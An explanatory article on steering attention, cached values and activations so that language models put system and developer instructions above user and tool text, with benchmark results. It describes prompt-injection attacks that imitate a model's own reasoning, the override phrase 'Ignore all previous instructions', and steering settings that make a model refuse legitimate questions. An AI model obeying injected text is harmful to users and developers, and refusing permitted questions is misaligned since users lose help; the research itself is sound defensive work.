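# Steering attention and activations to strengthen system and developer instructions

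## Privileged instructions and the parts of a transformer that can be edited

Language models such as ChatGPT and Claude take instructions as text from several sources. The company that builds a product on a model writes a system or developer message with the product's rules. The customer types requests, and software adds web pages, files and search results. Developers intend the product's rules to take priority when these texts conflict, but models often follow the customer or even a web page instead. Inference-time steering is one family of remedies. It changes some quantity inside the model while it runs, such as the weight that the system message receives, without changing the trained parameters. The main alternative, hierarchy fine-tuning, trains those parameters on examples of conflicts. Which quantity to change depends on how the model processes a prompt.

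### Roles and precedence

A chat application passes the model a list of messages, each with a role. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, defines five roles. System messages come from OpenAI, developer messages from the customer who builds an application, and user messages from the people who use it. Assistant messages are the model's own earlier output, and tool messages contain the output of programs such as a browser. The application, not the model, sets these roles. Many openly released models have no separate developer role, so the developer writes the system message. Privileged text is the part of the prompt, usually the system or developer message, that the model should follow when instructions conflict.

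OpenAI ranks its own fixed rules first, then system, developer and user instructions, then default guidelines that context can override. Content such as tool output and quoted text ranks last and has no authority, no matter who quotes it. Within one level, a later instruction replaces an earlier one. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026) gives a similar order of Anthropic, then "operators" who build products, then users. It adds that the order is not strict, because users keep some entitlements that operators cannot remove, and an operator who asks for something clearly harmful loses trust.

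Suppose the system message says "answer in English" and the user says "answer in French", then asks a question. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (Zeng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses this pair to define the problem. The conflict is realistic, since Anthropic explicitly lets operators stop users from changing the response language. The model respects precedence if it follows the privileged instruction even when a lower-ranked one contradicts it, so here it should answer in English. Both instructions are harmless and easy to carry out, so a French answer suggests that the model failed to rank them correctly rather than that it lacked the skill to follow the system message.

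In this example, the French instruction comes later, so it should win if both instructions were in user messages. But the English instruction has priority because of its role, so a model that relies on recency alone will get the answer wrong.

Published rankings of instructions describe how models are meant to behave. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) acknowledges that the company's production models do not yet fully match the Model Spec, partly because training cannot cover every situation and can generalise in unintended ways.

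### One stream of tokens

Before the model runs, formatting code called the chat template writes the list of messages out as one string. In OpenAI's format for its open-weight gpt-oss models, a special marker opens each message, the name of the role follows, a second marker opens the content, and a third closes the message. A tokenizer then cuts the string into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model receives them as a single sequence of numbers.

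The transformer, the type of neural network behind these models, has no separate input for privileged text. The word "system" and the markers around it are a handful of tokens among hundreds or thousands, and they matter only to the extent that training has made the processing of other tokens depend on them. Some templates omit even these tokens. In *How Language Models Choose Sides*, Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026) point out that the template of Gemma-3-27B, an open-weight Google model, has no system role and puts the system text into the user's turn. They found that moving an instruction into the system message made almost no difference to that model's choices, and they suggest the template as a plausible cause. Other causes are possible, since they found just as little effect in the smaller Gemma-4-E2B and did not report that its template lacks a system role.

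The application, however, built the string, so it can record where each message starts and ends. It can mark "answer in English" and "answer in French" as two spans (runs of consecutive tokens) and treat them differently during the computation.

### How attention combines the prompt

A transformer first replaces every token with a vector, its embedding. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each token has a running hidden state, the residual stream, and each layer adds two updates to it:

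$$\mathbf{h}^{(\ell)} = \mathbf{h}^{(\ell-1)} + \Delta\mathbf{h}_{\text{attention}}^{(\ell)} + \Delta\mathbf{h}_{\text{MLP}}^{(\ell)}$$

The MLP is a small network that works on each token separately. Attention moves information between tokens, so an instruction such as "answer in English" can influence a word of the reply only through attention.

Within a layer, attention runs in parallel units called heads. A head multiplies each token's hidden state by three learned matrices to produce a query, a key and a value. The current token's query and the other tokens' keys determine how much it draws on each of them, and the values are what it draws. For a current token with query $\mathbf{q}$, and for keys $\mathbf{k}_t$ and values $\mathbf{v}_t$ at positions $t$, the head computes

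$$s_t = \frac{\mathbf{q}\cdot\mathbf{k}_t}{\sqrt{d}}, \qquad \alpha_t = \frac{e^{s_t}}{\sum_u e^{s_u}}, \qquad \mathbf{o} = \sum_t \alpha_t \mathbf{v}_t$$

where $d$ is the length of the query and key vectors. The $s_t$ are raw scores. The middle formula, the softmax, turns them into positive weights that add up to one, and the head's output $\mathbf{o}$ is the weighted sum of the values. Another learned matrix maps that output back into the residual stream.

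Attention weights are sensitive to changes in the scores. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a head compares only two tokens, "English" with a score of 1 and "French" with a score of 2. Their weights are about 0.27 and 0.73, and adding 2 to the score for "English" swaps them. Because the weights must add up to one, raising one token's weight lowers the weight of every other token, including tokens unrelated to the conflict.

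After the last layer, the model compares the final token's hidden state with a learned vector for every entry in its vocabulary. This gives each entry a score, called a logit, and a second softmax turns the logits into probabilities for the next token. In the running example, the main candidates for the first token are an English opening word and a French one. Zeng and colleagues examined a failure of this kind, in which the reply opened with "Je", and found attention concentrated on the user's instruction rather than the system's, especially in the later layers. This is a single illustrative prompt, but it gives the basic reason to try editing attention.

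Each token can attend only to itself and to earlier tokens, so the hidden states of a system message at the start of the prompt do not depend on what the user writes after it. But by the end of the prompt, the hidden states of the user's tokens may contain information from the system message, and those of the question may contain information from "answer in French". Turning attention away from that instruction only at the end of the prompt will not remove what other tokens have already copied from it.

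### Prefill, decoding and the cache

Generation has two phases. In prefill, the model processes the whole prompt in one pass and stores each token's keys and values at every layer in the key-value cache. In decoding, it produces the reply one token at a time. For each new token, the model computes a new query, key and value, and reuses the stored keys and values of all earlier tokens.

Because of the two phases, some interventions last longer than others. A change to attention scores lasts for one step, so a program has to repeat it for every new token to maintain the effect. A change to the cache persists. Zeng and colleagues edit the stored values once, after prefill, and decoding uses the edited values until the end of the reply.

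Many current models also save memory by letting several query heads share one set of keys and values, which is called grouped-query attention. Llama-3.1-8B, an open-weight Meta model common in this research, has 32 query heads per layer but eight sets of keys and values, so four query heads share each set. A program can still change the attention scores of one query head alone, but changing a stored value for one head also changes it for the other three. This matters for methods that try to single out the heads responsible for a failure.

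That leaves five places to intervene:

- At the input embeddings, a developer can insert extra vectors that match no word, after optimizing them to make the model behave as intended.
- At the attention scores, a program can raise or lower the scores of a marked span, which is attention steering.
- In the key-value cache, it can rescale or replace the stored keys or values of a span, so that later tokens receive something different from it.
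- In the hidden states, it can add a vector to the residual stream at a chosen layer or remove one, which is activation steering.
- At the output probabilities, it can run the model on two versions of the prompt and use the difference between the results to shift the choice of the next token.

### Why the role label is a weak signal

In ordinary conversations, the label and style of a message agree. User messages, for example, carry the user label and read like requests. Training on such data rewards a model for using either cue, so the model need not learn to prefer the label. It is also hard for researchers to tell which cue the model uses, because a classifier trained on ordinary conversations could succeed by picking up style.

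Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, found a way around this. They took 250 passages of ordinary text, each 1,024 tokens long, from two language-model training datasets. They wrapped each passage in the tags for each of five roles in turn, so the same words appeared under every label: system, user, tool, assistant, and the private reasoning that some models write before answering. At each layer they then trained a role probe, a simple classifier (logistic regression) that takes a token's hidden state and returns a probability for each role. They excluded the tags from the training data and added filler text so that the probe could not infer the role from position. They counted a probe as valid only if it also identified roles in real conversations, a kind of text absent from its training data.

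Such a probe can learn only the trace that a tag leaves on the text inside it. Yet the probes responded strongly to style. In one conversation about growing tomatoes, text from the model's own reasoning scored 85% on the reasoning role with the correct tags and 83% with no tags. When Ye and colleagues put the whole conversation inside user tags, the reasoning text still scored 85% on the reasoning role and only 2% on the user role.

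They repeated the test on four open-weight models, using 200 conversations. Under its proper tag, user-written text scored between 84% and almost 100% for the user role. Under a tool tag, its user-role score should have been close to zero, but it was 76–88%, and its tool-role score never reached 20%.

This matters for prompt injection, in which someone places text in user input, a document or a tool output to make the model follow an instruction it should not. Ye and colleagues exploited the confusion they had measured by inserting text that imitates the model's own reasoning into a message with low authority. The attack success rate, the share of attempts that the model obeys, averaged 61%. When they rewrote the same arguments in plainer language, the rate fell to 10%, so the content of the arguments contributed little to the attack's success.

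The probe readings, taken before the model wrote anything, also predicted which attempts would succeed. Across 626 attempts with imitated reasoning, success rose from 9% in the group with the lowest reasoning scores to 90% in the group with the highest. A second experiment used 1,000 injections of a more conventional kind, in which a web page contained a fixed command and only the framing around it varied. Their success rate rose from 2% to 70% as the command's user-role score increased. The score remained a strong predictor after the researchers controlled for the role the framing claimed.

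The evidence supports a slightly weaker claim than Ye and colleagues' conclusion that the boundary between roles does not exist in the model's internal representation. The tag did shift the readings (in gpt-oss-20b, moving user text into a tool tag lowered its user score from 99.7% to 87.6%), so some trace of the boundary remains, and a probe trained differently might recover more. The experiments also varied the text and observed the hidden states, but did not edit the role representation directly to see whether behaviour followed. They do establish that style outweighs the tag on this measure, and that the measure tracks obedience closely enough to take seriously.

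Position seems to be the dominant cue for system messages. Ye and colleagues removed the tags from 200 conversations, shuffled the turns, and inserted a correctly tagged system prompt 100 tokens in. The prompt scored about 5% on the system role, while untagged text at the beginning scored close to 100%. Even when the system prompt was in its normal place, its score fell quickly from its first tokens to its later ones. If that carries over to deployed products, "answer in English" near the end of a long system message would probably register less strongly as a system instruction than the same words in the first line. They ran this test only on gpt-oss-20b, and other models may differ because developers train system prompts in different ways.

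The same probes also help predict what happens when system and user instructions conflict with no attacker involved. On 160 such prompts, the ratio of system score to user score predicted whether the model would follow the user with an AUC of 0.74, compared with 0.59 for prompt length. (AUC is the chance that the predictor ranks a random case where the model follows the user above a random case where it follows the system, so 0.5 is guessing.) Role confusion therefore seems to partly explain these failures, but much remains unexplained. A model could also represent the roles correctly and still favour the user.

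Steering by marked spans is attractive because the application's record of who wrote what does not depend on how the text sounds. But if a user pastes an email into a request without quotation marks, the application records it all as one user message, with no boundary between the user's words and the email.

### Ranking instructions and separating them from data

"Answer in French" can be wrong to follow for two reasons. When the user writes it, it is a legitimate instruction, but a rule about language in the system message overrides it. Without that rule, the model should answer in French. When the sentence appears in a web page that the user wants summarised, it has no authority, so the model should not treat it as a command even if nothing in the prompt contradicts it.

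The first problem is instruction hierarchy, which means ranking instructions that each have some authority. The second is instruction-data separation, which means treating external content as material to work on. For the second, OpenAI has a rule that models should treat instructions inside tool output and quoted text as information, and Anthropic has nearly the same rule for documents, search results and tool results. Ye and colleagues see this separation as the purpose of having separate user and tool roles.

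A method can solve one of these problems without solving the other. Boosting "answer in English" may settle the language dispute, but it does not stop the model from obeying a web page that asks for the user's passwords if the system message never mentions passwords. Suppressing the untrusted span entirely is the crudest fix for the second problem, and it fails because the model cannot summarise a web page it cannot draw on. Whether text should be treated as data or instructions can also depend on the task. OpenAI gives the example of a coding assistant that finds a file of project instructions in the user's own directory. The user probably wants the assistant to follow those instructions, although they arrive as tool output.

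## Measuring whether a model puts system instructions first

When the system message asks for English and the user asks for French, a model that answers in French may have ranked the two instructions wrongly. But it may also follow whichever instruction comes last, regardless of role, or favour French. With harder instructions, such as an exact word limit, it may be unable to comply at all. OpenAI warned in *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) that such an inability can look like a ranking failure. A developer who confuses the two may boost an instruction that already has enough influence on the model. To avoid this, a test has to measure whether the model can follow each instruction alone, and which one it follows when neither outranks the other.

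### Contradictions that a program can check

*Control Illusion* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2025) tests models with pairs of constraints that no response can satisfy together. A program can check each constraint, so no human or model has to judge the output.

| Conflict | One constraint | The opposing constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Language | Entirely in English | Entirely in French |
| Case | All capital letters | All lowercase letters |
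| Length | At least 300 words | Fewer than 50 words |
| Sentences | At least 10 | Fewer than 5 |
| Keywords | Include two given words | Avoid both words |
| Keyword frequency | Use "like" at least 5 times | Use it fewer than 2 times |

Geng and colleagues combined each pair of opposing constraints with 100 everyday writing tasks, such as a blog post about a trip to Japan. The system message holds one constraint, and the user message holds the task and the other constraint. They then swapped the two constraints, which brought the total to 1,200 prompts. They also wrote a longer, more realistic version of each prompt.

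The program sorts the responses to conflict prompts into three groups. $R_1$, the primary-constraint accuracy, is the share that satisfies only the privileged (higher-ranked) constraint. $R_2$ is the share that satisfies only the other constraint, and $R_3$ is the share that satisfies neither.

Six models from 2024 obeyed a single constraint 75–91% of the time. When constraints conflicted, the models' average accuracy in following the primary one ranged from 9.6% for Qwen2.5-7B to 45.8% for GPT-4o mini. On the short prompts, Llama-3.1-70B's accuracy fell from 89.9% with a single constraint to 14.2% with a conflict, so an inability to follow the constraints explains little of its failure.

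A low $R_1$ does not mean that the user's instruction won all the other cases, because some responses satisfy neither constraint, such as a 150-word response to the length conflict. Geng and colleagues therefore also report $R_1/(R_1+R_2)$, which leaves those responses out. Of the 12% of responses in which GPT-4o openly acknowledged the contradiction, 47.9% followed only the system message, 0.7% followed only the user, and 51.4% satisfied neither. When GPT-4o failed to follow the system message in these cases, it almost always failed to follow the user as well.

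Geng and colleagues also put both constraints into the user message, in both orders, to see which one each model tends to follow when both have the same role. All six models tended to choose lowercase over capitals and to avoid the given keywords. A lowercase instruction in the system message will therefore seem to have more authority than an instruction to use capitals.

### Dividing the prompt among roles

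Even without any contradiction, a model may do worse when its instructions are spread over several messages. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *IHEval*, measured this separately. Their benchmark has 3,538 examples in nine tasks, which cover formatting rules, language tasks such as extracting verbs, the protection of a password, and the use of tool output. Each task has three settings:

- In the reference setting, one user message contains everything, with no contradiction.
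- In the aligned setting, the same content is divided among the roles, still with no contradiction.
- In the conflict setting, a lower-ranked message adds an incompatible instruction. The system message might ask for the verbs in a text, for example, while the user asks for a Spanish translation.

Programs score how well the response completes the higher-ranked task. For most tasks, they average a strict score on the whole response and a loose one that doesn't penalize a short introductory remark. A response loses marks if it carries out both instructions or asks the user which to follow.

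| Model | Reference | Aligned | Conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 91.9 | 91.0 | 70.0 |
| Qwen-2 72B | 87.6 | 85.7 | 47.8 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 92.3 | 78.8 | 14.0 |

Llama-3.1-70B scored 13.5 points below the reference setting even when no instructions conflicted, and more than half of that loss came from a single tool-use task. It lost another 65 points when instructions did conflict, and only this second drop is evidence that the model fails to put system instructions first. Comparing the reference setting directly with the conflict setting would have combined the two drops and overstated the problem.

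The conflict scores also depend on wording. On the text-generation tasks, models averaged 28.3 when both instructions were worded mildly. Stricter wording of the higher-ranked instruction raised the average to 50.6, and stricter wording of the conflicting instruction lowered it to 10.4. Comparisons between two models, or between a model with and without steering, therefore need to use the same wording.

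The order of instructions matters even more. In two-turn conversations, six models averaged 79.6 for following the system message's formatting rule when nothing contradicted it (the reference setting). The score fell to 59.5 when the first user turn and the model's reply had broken the rule, and to 17.7 when the current user message also asked for a different format. When Zhang and colleagues moved the rule into the current user message, the score was 84.2 despite the contradictory first turn. A model that ignored roles and always obeyed the latest instruction would produce much the same pattern. The three settings with the rule in the system message cannot rule out this explanation, because the reference setting contains no contradiction.

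### A conflict without roles

The missing control is to give the model the same two contradictory instructions, in the same order, inside one user message. Balp-Straffon and colleagues include this control in their benchmark of 41 pairs of opposing constraints, such as JSON against plain English, bulleted against numbered lists, past against present tense, and starting with "Hello" against starting with "Greetings". Each constraint has a verifier, a program with fixed rules that checks whether a response satisfies it.

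| Condition | System message | User message |
|---|---|---|
| A | One constraint | Task only |
| B | Empty | One constraint and the task |
| C | One constraint | The opposing constraint and the task |
| D | Empty | Both constraints and the task |

Conditions A and B test whether the model can follow each constraint from either position. Condition C puts the constraints in conflict, and condition D presents the same conflict without roles.

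Every pair runs in both directions and with 50 tasks. Condition C also combines five wordings of the system message with five of the user message. The system wordings range from the bare constraint to a claim that the configuration "is locked", and the user wordings include a plea and "Ignore all previous instructions". The other three conditions use one wording each. That gives

$$41 \times 2 \times 50 \times (25 + 3) = 114{,}800$$

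prompts per model.

The system compliance rate, SCR, is primary-constraint accuracy in condition C. The System Authority Delta compares it with condition D:

$$\text{SAD} = \text{SCR}_C^{\text{bare}} - D_{\text{first}}$$

Here $\text{SCR}_C^{\text{bare}}$ is the compliance rate with the bare wordings, and $D_{\text{first}}$ is how often the model follows the first of the two instructions when both are in the user message. The first instruction is the right comparison because the system message also comes first.

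Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model faces the benchmark's English–Spanish pair on all 50 tasks:

| Order of the instructions | C: follows the system message | D: follows the first instruction |
|---|---|---|
| English, then Spanish | 45 of 50 | 40 of 50 |
| Spanish, then English | 15 of 50 | 5 of 50 |
| Both orders together | 60 of 100 | 45 of 100 |

The SAD is $0.60 - 0.45 = +0.15$. The model complies with an English system message 90% of the time, but mostly because it tends to answer in English anyway. It answers in English 80% of the time when neither instruction comes from the system, and it follows a Spanish system message only 30% of the time. Testing only an English system message could therefore overstate how much the model prioritizes system instructions.

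Running both directions balances out a preference for one language or format, but not a preference for the first or last instruction, because the system message comes first in both directions. A model that always obeyed the first instruction would get a perfect SCR of 1, but it would also follow the first instruction every time in condition D, so its SAD would be 0. A model that always obeyed the last instruction would have an SCR of 0 and also a SAD of 0. Without condition D, the first model would seem to prioritize system instructions and the second to disregard them, though neither uses roles at all.

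SAD measures how much the role contributes, not how well the product works. Under OpenAI's rules the later of two user instructions wins, so an ideal model would have an SCR of 1, a $D_{\text{first}}$ of 0 and a SAD of 1. A model that always obeys the first instruction would have a SAD of 0 but would still satisfy a developer in these tests, as long as the developer's rule came first. Judging whether a model needs repair therefore requires both SCR and SAD.

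### Results for eight open-weight models

In conditions A and B, every model complied at a rate of at least 0.94. Under conflict, SCR ran from 0.10 to 0.96, so nearly all of that spread comes from how the models settle conflicts. Balp-Straffon and colleagues divided the models into three regimes by SAD:

| Model | SAD | Regime | Responses that comment on the conflict | Responses with a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
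| Gemma-4-31B | +0.45 | Hierarchy | 4.1% | 3.0% |
| gpt-oss-20b | +0.20 | Hierarchy | 0.3% | 4.2% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | +0.19 | Hierarchy | 15.2% | 1.2% |
| Gemma-3-27B | +0.02 | No effect | 34.3% | 0.9% |
| Gemma-4-E2B | −0.03 | No effect | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.15 | Anti-hierarchy | 0.4% | 0.1% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −0.26 | Anti-hierarchy | 6.3% | 4.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.29 | Anti-hierarchy | 5.9% | 6.9% |

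The negative SAD values are surprising. Llama-3.1-8B, which had the lowest SCR (0.10), had a SAD of −0.29, meaning that it followed the same sentence 29 percentage points more often as the first line of a user message than as a system message. A tendency to obey the latest instruction might explain the low SCR, but it cannot explain the negative SAD by itself, because the instructions come in the same order in both cases. For this model, putting a rule in the system message seems to weaken it.

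Within the Gemma 4 family, SAD rises with model size. Size does not explain the overall pattern, though, because Llama-3.3-70B scores almost as far below zero as Llama-3.1-8B. Differences in training are a more likely cause, but the benchmark does not test this.

Wording also affects the regimes differently. "Ignore all previous instructions" cut SCR to 0.02 or less on both Llama models, while Gemma-4-31B's SCR stayed high under every combination of wordings. A system message that claimed absolute priority raised SCR by 0.27 on gpt-oss-20b but barely changed it on Llama-3.1-8B.

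Gemma-3-27B mentioned the conflict between instructions in a third of its responses but still did not prioritize the system message.

### Excluding broken text

Verifiers check surface features and can misclassify unusual responses. Balp-Straffon and colleagues had to revise 19 of their 41 verifiers after checking the labels against the text. Even after the revisions, the tense verifier mainly counted past-tense verbs and treated their absence as present tense, so it accepted a future-tense response as present tense.

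Ordinary outputs rarely trigger such mistakes, but steering can make them common. When an intervention is too strong, the model often repeats the same words until it reaches its length limit. This repeated text contains no past-tense verbs, numbered list or JSON, so it can be counted as obeying a system message that forbids any of these.

One steering setting produced a raw SCR of 0.276, mostly because broken text was counted as compliance. This was about double the unsteered rate of 0.132, which was measured on the same four conflicts with broken text excluded. Of the setting's 768 outputs, 98.3% were repetition loops, so only about 13 were not. An SCR of 0.276 means about 212 counted successes, so at least 199 of them must have been loops.

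Balp-Straffon and colleagues correct for this by labelling the quality of every output with a set of rules and computing

$$\text{genuine SCR} = \frac{|S_{\text{sys}} \cap G|}{|G|}$$

where $S_{\text{sys}}$ is the set of outputs that follow the system instruction and $G$ is the set of outputs with genuine text. In words, it is the compliance rate among usable responses.

Genuine SCR also has a weakness, because it leaves broken outputs out of the denominator too. If 10 of the 13 usable outputs had followed the system message, genuine SCR would have been 0.77 even though the setting broke almost every output. Papers that report genuine SCR should therefore also give the share of outputs that were genuine. Another option is to divide the genuine successes by all outputs, which penalises a method for each response it breaks.

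### Which current models still fail

The strongest closed models almost never fail standard tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a 99.99% success rate against automated attacks in which a user tries to override system or developer instructions. OpenAI trained the model against an automated attacker from the same programme, so it may fail more often on other kinds of conflict. Smaller models have had more room to improve. Before extra training, GPT-5 Mini scored 0.84 on OpenAI's internal test of system–user conflicts and 0.83 on developer–user conflicts. *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026) reports an average of 84.1% for the same model across 16 hierarchy benchmarks.

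Steering needs access to a model's internals, so the open-weight models matter more for most developers. *IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) tested 32 model configurations on 499 system–user conflicts and 299 prompts without a conflict, five times each. The rules cover permitted topics, confidential data and tool use as well as formatting. The last column below subtracts the conflict score from the score without a conflict. This difference is only a rough measure of failure to put system instructions first, because the two sets of prompts differ.

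| Model | Weights | Without conflict | With conflict | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, medium reasoning | Closed | 99.5% | 98.3% | 1.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Closed | 99.0% | 97.5% | 1.5 |
| Gemma 4 31B, reasoning on | Open | 98.9% | 95.6% | 3.3 |
| Gemma 4 31B, reasoning off | Open | 100.0% | 92.3% | 7.7 |
| GLM 5 | Open | 96.4% | 86.3% | 10.1 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | Open | 86.8% | 71.1% | 15.7 |
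| Kimi K2.5 | Open | 96.6% | 79.8% | 16.8 |
| Qwen 3 Next 80B | Open | 93.1% | 71.6% | 21.5 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | Open | 98.1% | 73.9% | 24.2 |
| Qwen 3 235B | Open | 94.8% | 60.4% | 34.4 |
| GLM 4.7 Flash | Open | 90.8% | 56.4% | 34.4 |

Qwen 3 235B, GLM 4.7 Flash, MiniMax M2.5 and Qwen 3 Next clearly violate system instructions often enough to make steering worthwhile, as do the two Llama models and Qwen2.5-7B from the 41-conflict benchmark. The averages understate the problem because some IH-Benchmark system messages reinforce their rule with warnings against overrides. When the system message stated its rule plainly and the user directly asked the model to break it, Qwen 3 235B followed the system message only 33.1% of the time.

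The case for steering is much weaker for Gemma 4 31B. Turning on the model's reasoning already closes more than half of the gap, leaving only three points to gain from a method that may damage other behaviour. A gain measured on Llama-3.1-8B is therefore weak evidence of how much the same method would help a model of this kind.

Scores from different benchmarks should not be compared directly. GPT-4o averaged 41% in *Control Illusion*, 70% in the conflict setting of *IHEval* and 86% in *IH-Benchmark*. Much of the difference comes from the tasks. GPT-4o scored 49.5% on *IHEval*'s single-turn formatting conflicts, close to its 47.0% with the short prompts in *Control Illusion*. *IH-Benchmark* also counts a refusal as a pass when the rule is a prohibition. It has no counterpart to condition D, so it cannot show whether a model obeys because of the instruction's role or its position.

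Resolving conflicts between instructions gets much harder with more levels of authority. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) tests conflicts among many levels of privilege. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest of the thirteen models, at 42.7%. GPT-5.4 reached 39.4%, although its predecessor GPT-5 scored above 99% on OpenAI's two-level tests. This problem might affect an agent that takes orders from several people and programs, but not a product with only a system message and a user.

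A good average can also hide a particular rule that a model often breaks. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 93.1% on system–user conflicts overall but 81.6% on rules about which tools it may call. Across all 32 configurations, models obeyed a ban on every tool call 53.2% of the time, compared with 89.5% for a ban on one named tool. A developer whose product depends on such a ban should test that exact rule, with and without a user who asks for the opposite, before deciding whether the model needs steering.

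## What stronger prompts and contrastive decoding achieve without editing internals

The easiest remedy for a model that breaks its system instructions is to reword them. The next easiest is to change how a program picks each token from the output probabilities, without changing the model's computation. Editing attention, cached values or hidden states is worthwhile only if it works better than both.

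### Emphasis and reminders

Zeng and colleagues tested emphasis on the conflicts from *Control Illusion*. They added one sentence to the system message, "You must always follow this constraint", and measured primary-constraint accuracy:

| Model | Short prompts, plain | Short, with emphasis | Long prompts, plain | Long, with emphasis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.8% | 10.8% | 10.8% | 18.2% |
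| Qwen2.5-7B | 10.1% | 11.8% | 8.9% | 8.7% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 14.2% | 31.7% | 17.8% | 25.3% |

The sentence more than doubled Llama-3.1-70B's accuracy on short prompts but barely changed Qwen2.5-7B's. The best score was still below one third.

To explain this, Zeng and colleagues used direct logit attribution, which splits the next token's score into contributions from each attention head and each source token. They looked for heads in which the user's constraint contributed more than the system's. The pattern was nearly identical with and without the extra sentence, so they conclude that emphasis fails because it does not change which heads favour the user's text. This is plausible but not conclusive. The model mostly fails in both conditions, so similar patterns would be unsurprising whatever the cause. The explanation also does not show why the same sentence helped Llama-3.1-70B as much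 as it did.

A developer can also state the hierarchy explicitly. The *IHEval* benchmark includes a reminder that tells the model to put the system message first, then the current user message, then the conversation history and tool outputs. In Zeng and colleagues' tests, the reminder raised Llama-3.1-8B's average score on conflicts from 11.4 to 14.4, but it lowered the averages of all three Qwen2.5 models they tried (from 19.8 to 14.8 for the 7B model, for example). Some of Llama's scores on individual tasks changed more than its average. Its score for resisting users who try to hijack the response rose from 19.2 to 32.3, while its score on extraction tasks fell from 21.8 to 7.7.

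The reminder helped Llama-3.1-8B more when combined with V-Steer, Zeng and colleagues' method of editing stored values. It raised the average from 38.3 to 47.6, mostly by improving results on classification tasks. On Qwen2.5-7B, it lowered V-Steer's average from 37.0 to 33.0.

Some newer models respond better to prompting. In *IHDec*, Liu, Jang and colleagues (2026) wrote system prompts to encourage adherence and tested them on *IHEval*'s formatting conflicts. The prompts raised Qwen3-8B's score from 26.8 to 38.2 and Qwen3-4B's from 27.2 to 35.0, but cut Llama-3.1-8B's from 23.2 to 14.5. Balp-Straffon and colleagues saw a similar split between models when the system message claimed absolute priority. Results on Llama-3.1-8B therefore probably understate what a good prompt can do on other models.

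Marking off the system prompt with punctuation is less effective. *SyRuP* (Kim, Kang and Kim, 2026) enclosed the system prompt in asterisks to make its boundaries clearer, and the accuracy of Qwen2.5-1.5B on single-turn conflicts fell from 12.2% to 10.5%.

### Contrasting two system prompts

Contrastive decoding computes two sets of scores for the next token and favours tokens that score higher in one set than in the other. *Beyond Tokens* (2026), a survey of decoding methods, describes several uses, including a safety method called ROSE that contrasts a prompt with its reverse. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Steer Model beyond Assistant*, apply the idea to the system prompt. Their procedure for each token of the reply is:

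1. Run the model on the developer's system prompt, the user's message and the reply so far, and record the logits $z^{\text{sys}}$.
2. Run the same model on the same text, but with a default system prompt such as "You are a helpful assistant", and record the logits $z^{\text{def}}$.
3. Subtract the second set from the first. The difference shows how much the developer's prompt raises or lowers each token.
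4. Multiply the difference by a strength $\alpha$, add it to the first set, and sample the next token from the result.

In symbols, the new distribution is

$$p_\alpha = \text{softmax}\left(z^{\text{sys}} + \alpha\,(z^{\text{sys}} - z^{\text{def}})\right)$$

Log-probabilities can replace the logits, because they differ only by a constant that the softmax cancels. The probability of each token is then proportional to

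$$p_{\text{sys}} \times \left(\frac{p_{\text{sys}}}{p_{\text{def}}}\right)^{\alpha}$$

Take the English–French conflict again, with invented probabilities for two possible opening words:

| Opening word | Default prompt | System prompt ($\alpha=0$) | $\alpha=1$ | $\alpha=2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.62 | 0.86 |
| French | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.38 | 0.14 |

The system prompt triples the probability of the English word, but the French word is still more likely. At $\alpha=1$, the method multiplies each word's probability by its own factor again. The English word gets a weight of $0.30 \times 3 = 0.90$ and the French word $0.70 \times 0.78 = 0.54$, which rescale to 0.62 and 0.38.

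The method can only amplify an influence that already exists. If the system prompt did not change the two probabilities, both ratios would be 1 and raising the strength would have no effect. The method also amplifies the whole system prompt, including any persona or tone, not just the rule that the user contradicts.

### Gains and the limits of strength

Dong and colleagues tested five open-weight models on IFEval, a benchmark of instructions that a program can check. They moved the instructions into the system prompt and left the question in the user message. With the contrast at $\alpha=1$, strict accuracy rose by 8.5 points on Llama-3.1-8B and by 1.1 to 2.5 points on the other four models. The average gain in their results table is 3.1 points, although their text gives 5.2. Across five wordings of Qwen2.5-7B's system prompts, accuracy ranged from 56.8% to 63.8% without the contrast and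 from 65.0% to 68.6% with it, so the method made the exact wording matter less.

IFEval contains no conflict between system and user. Their test on OffTopicEval comes closer, because its system prompts restrict an assistant to one field, such as medicine, and users then ask about something else. Some of the off-topic questions are disguised to trick the model into answering. The results for Llama-3.1-8B show a serious side effect:

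| Contrast | $\alpha$ | Accepts questions in its field | Refuses off-topic questions | Refuses disguised ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 98.9% | 17.9% | 1.4% |
| Default prompt | 1 | 72.5% | 60.6% | 15.4% |
| Default prompt | 2 | 43.9% | 80.7% | 30.4% |
| Negative prompt | 3 | 96.2% | 62.8% | 4.8% |

With the default prompt as the contrast, the model refused more requests of every kind. At $\alpha=2$ it refused more than half of the legitimate questions. Acceptance falls on all five models in Dong and colleagues' table, although they describe it as stable.

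The last row replaces the default prompt with a description of the unwanted behaviour, an "overly helpful assistant" that answers every question regardless of its role. This contrast kept acceptance high and still made Llama refuse most ordinary off-topic questions. It did little against disguised ones, which the other four models refused less often than they did without steering. A developer who knows exactly how the model fails should probably try a negative prompt first, but not as protection against someone trying to get around the rule.

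Too strong a contrast also damages ordinary instruction following. At $\alpha=2$, four of the five models scored lower on IFEval than with no contrast. The formula suggests that this happens partly because, among tens of thousands of vocabulary entries, some have extreme probability ratios for reasons unrelated to the instruction, and raising $\alpha$ makes them much more likely to be selected. Suppose a stray fragment of code has a probability of 0.001 under the system prompt and 0.00001 under the default, a ratio of 100. In the English–French example, its chance of selection would be about 6% at $\alpha=1$ and 76% at $\alpha=2$.

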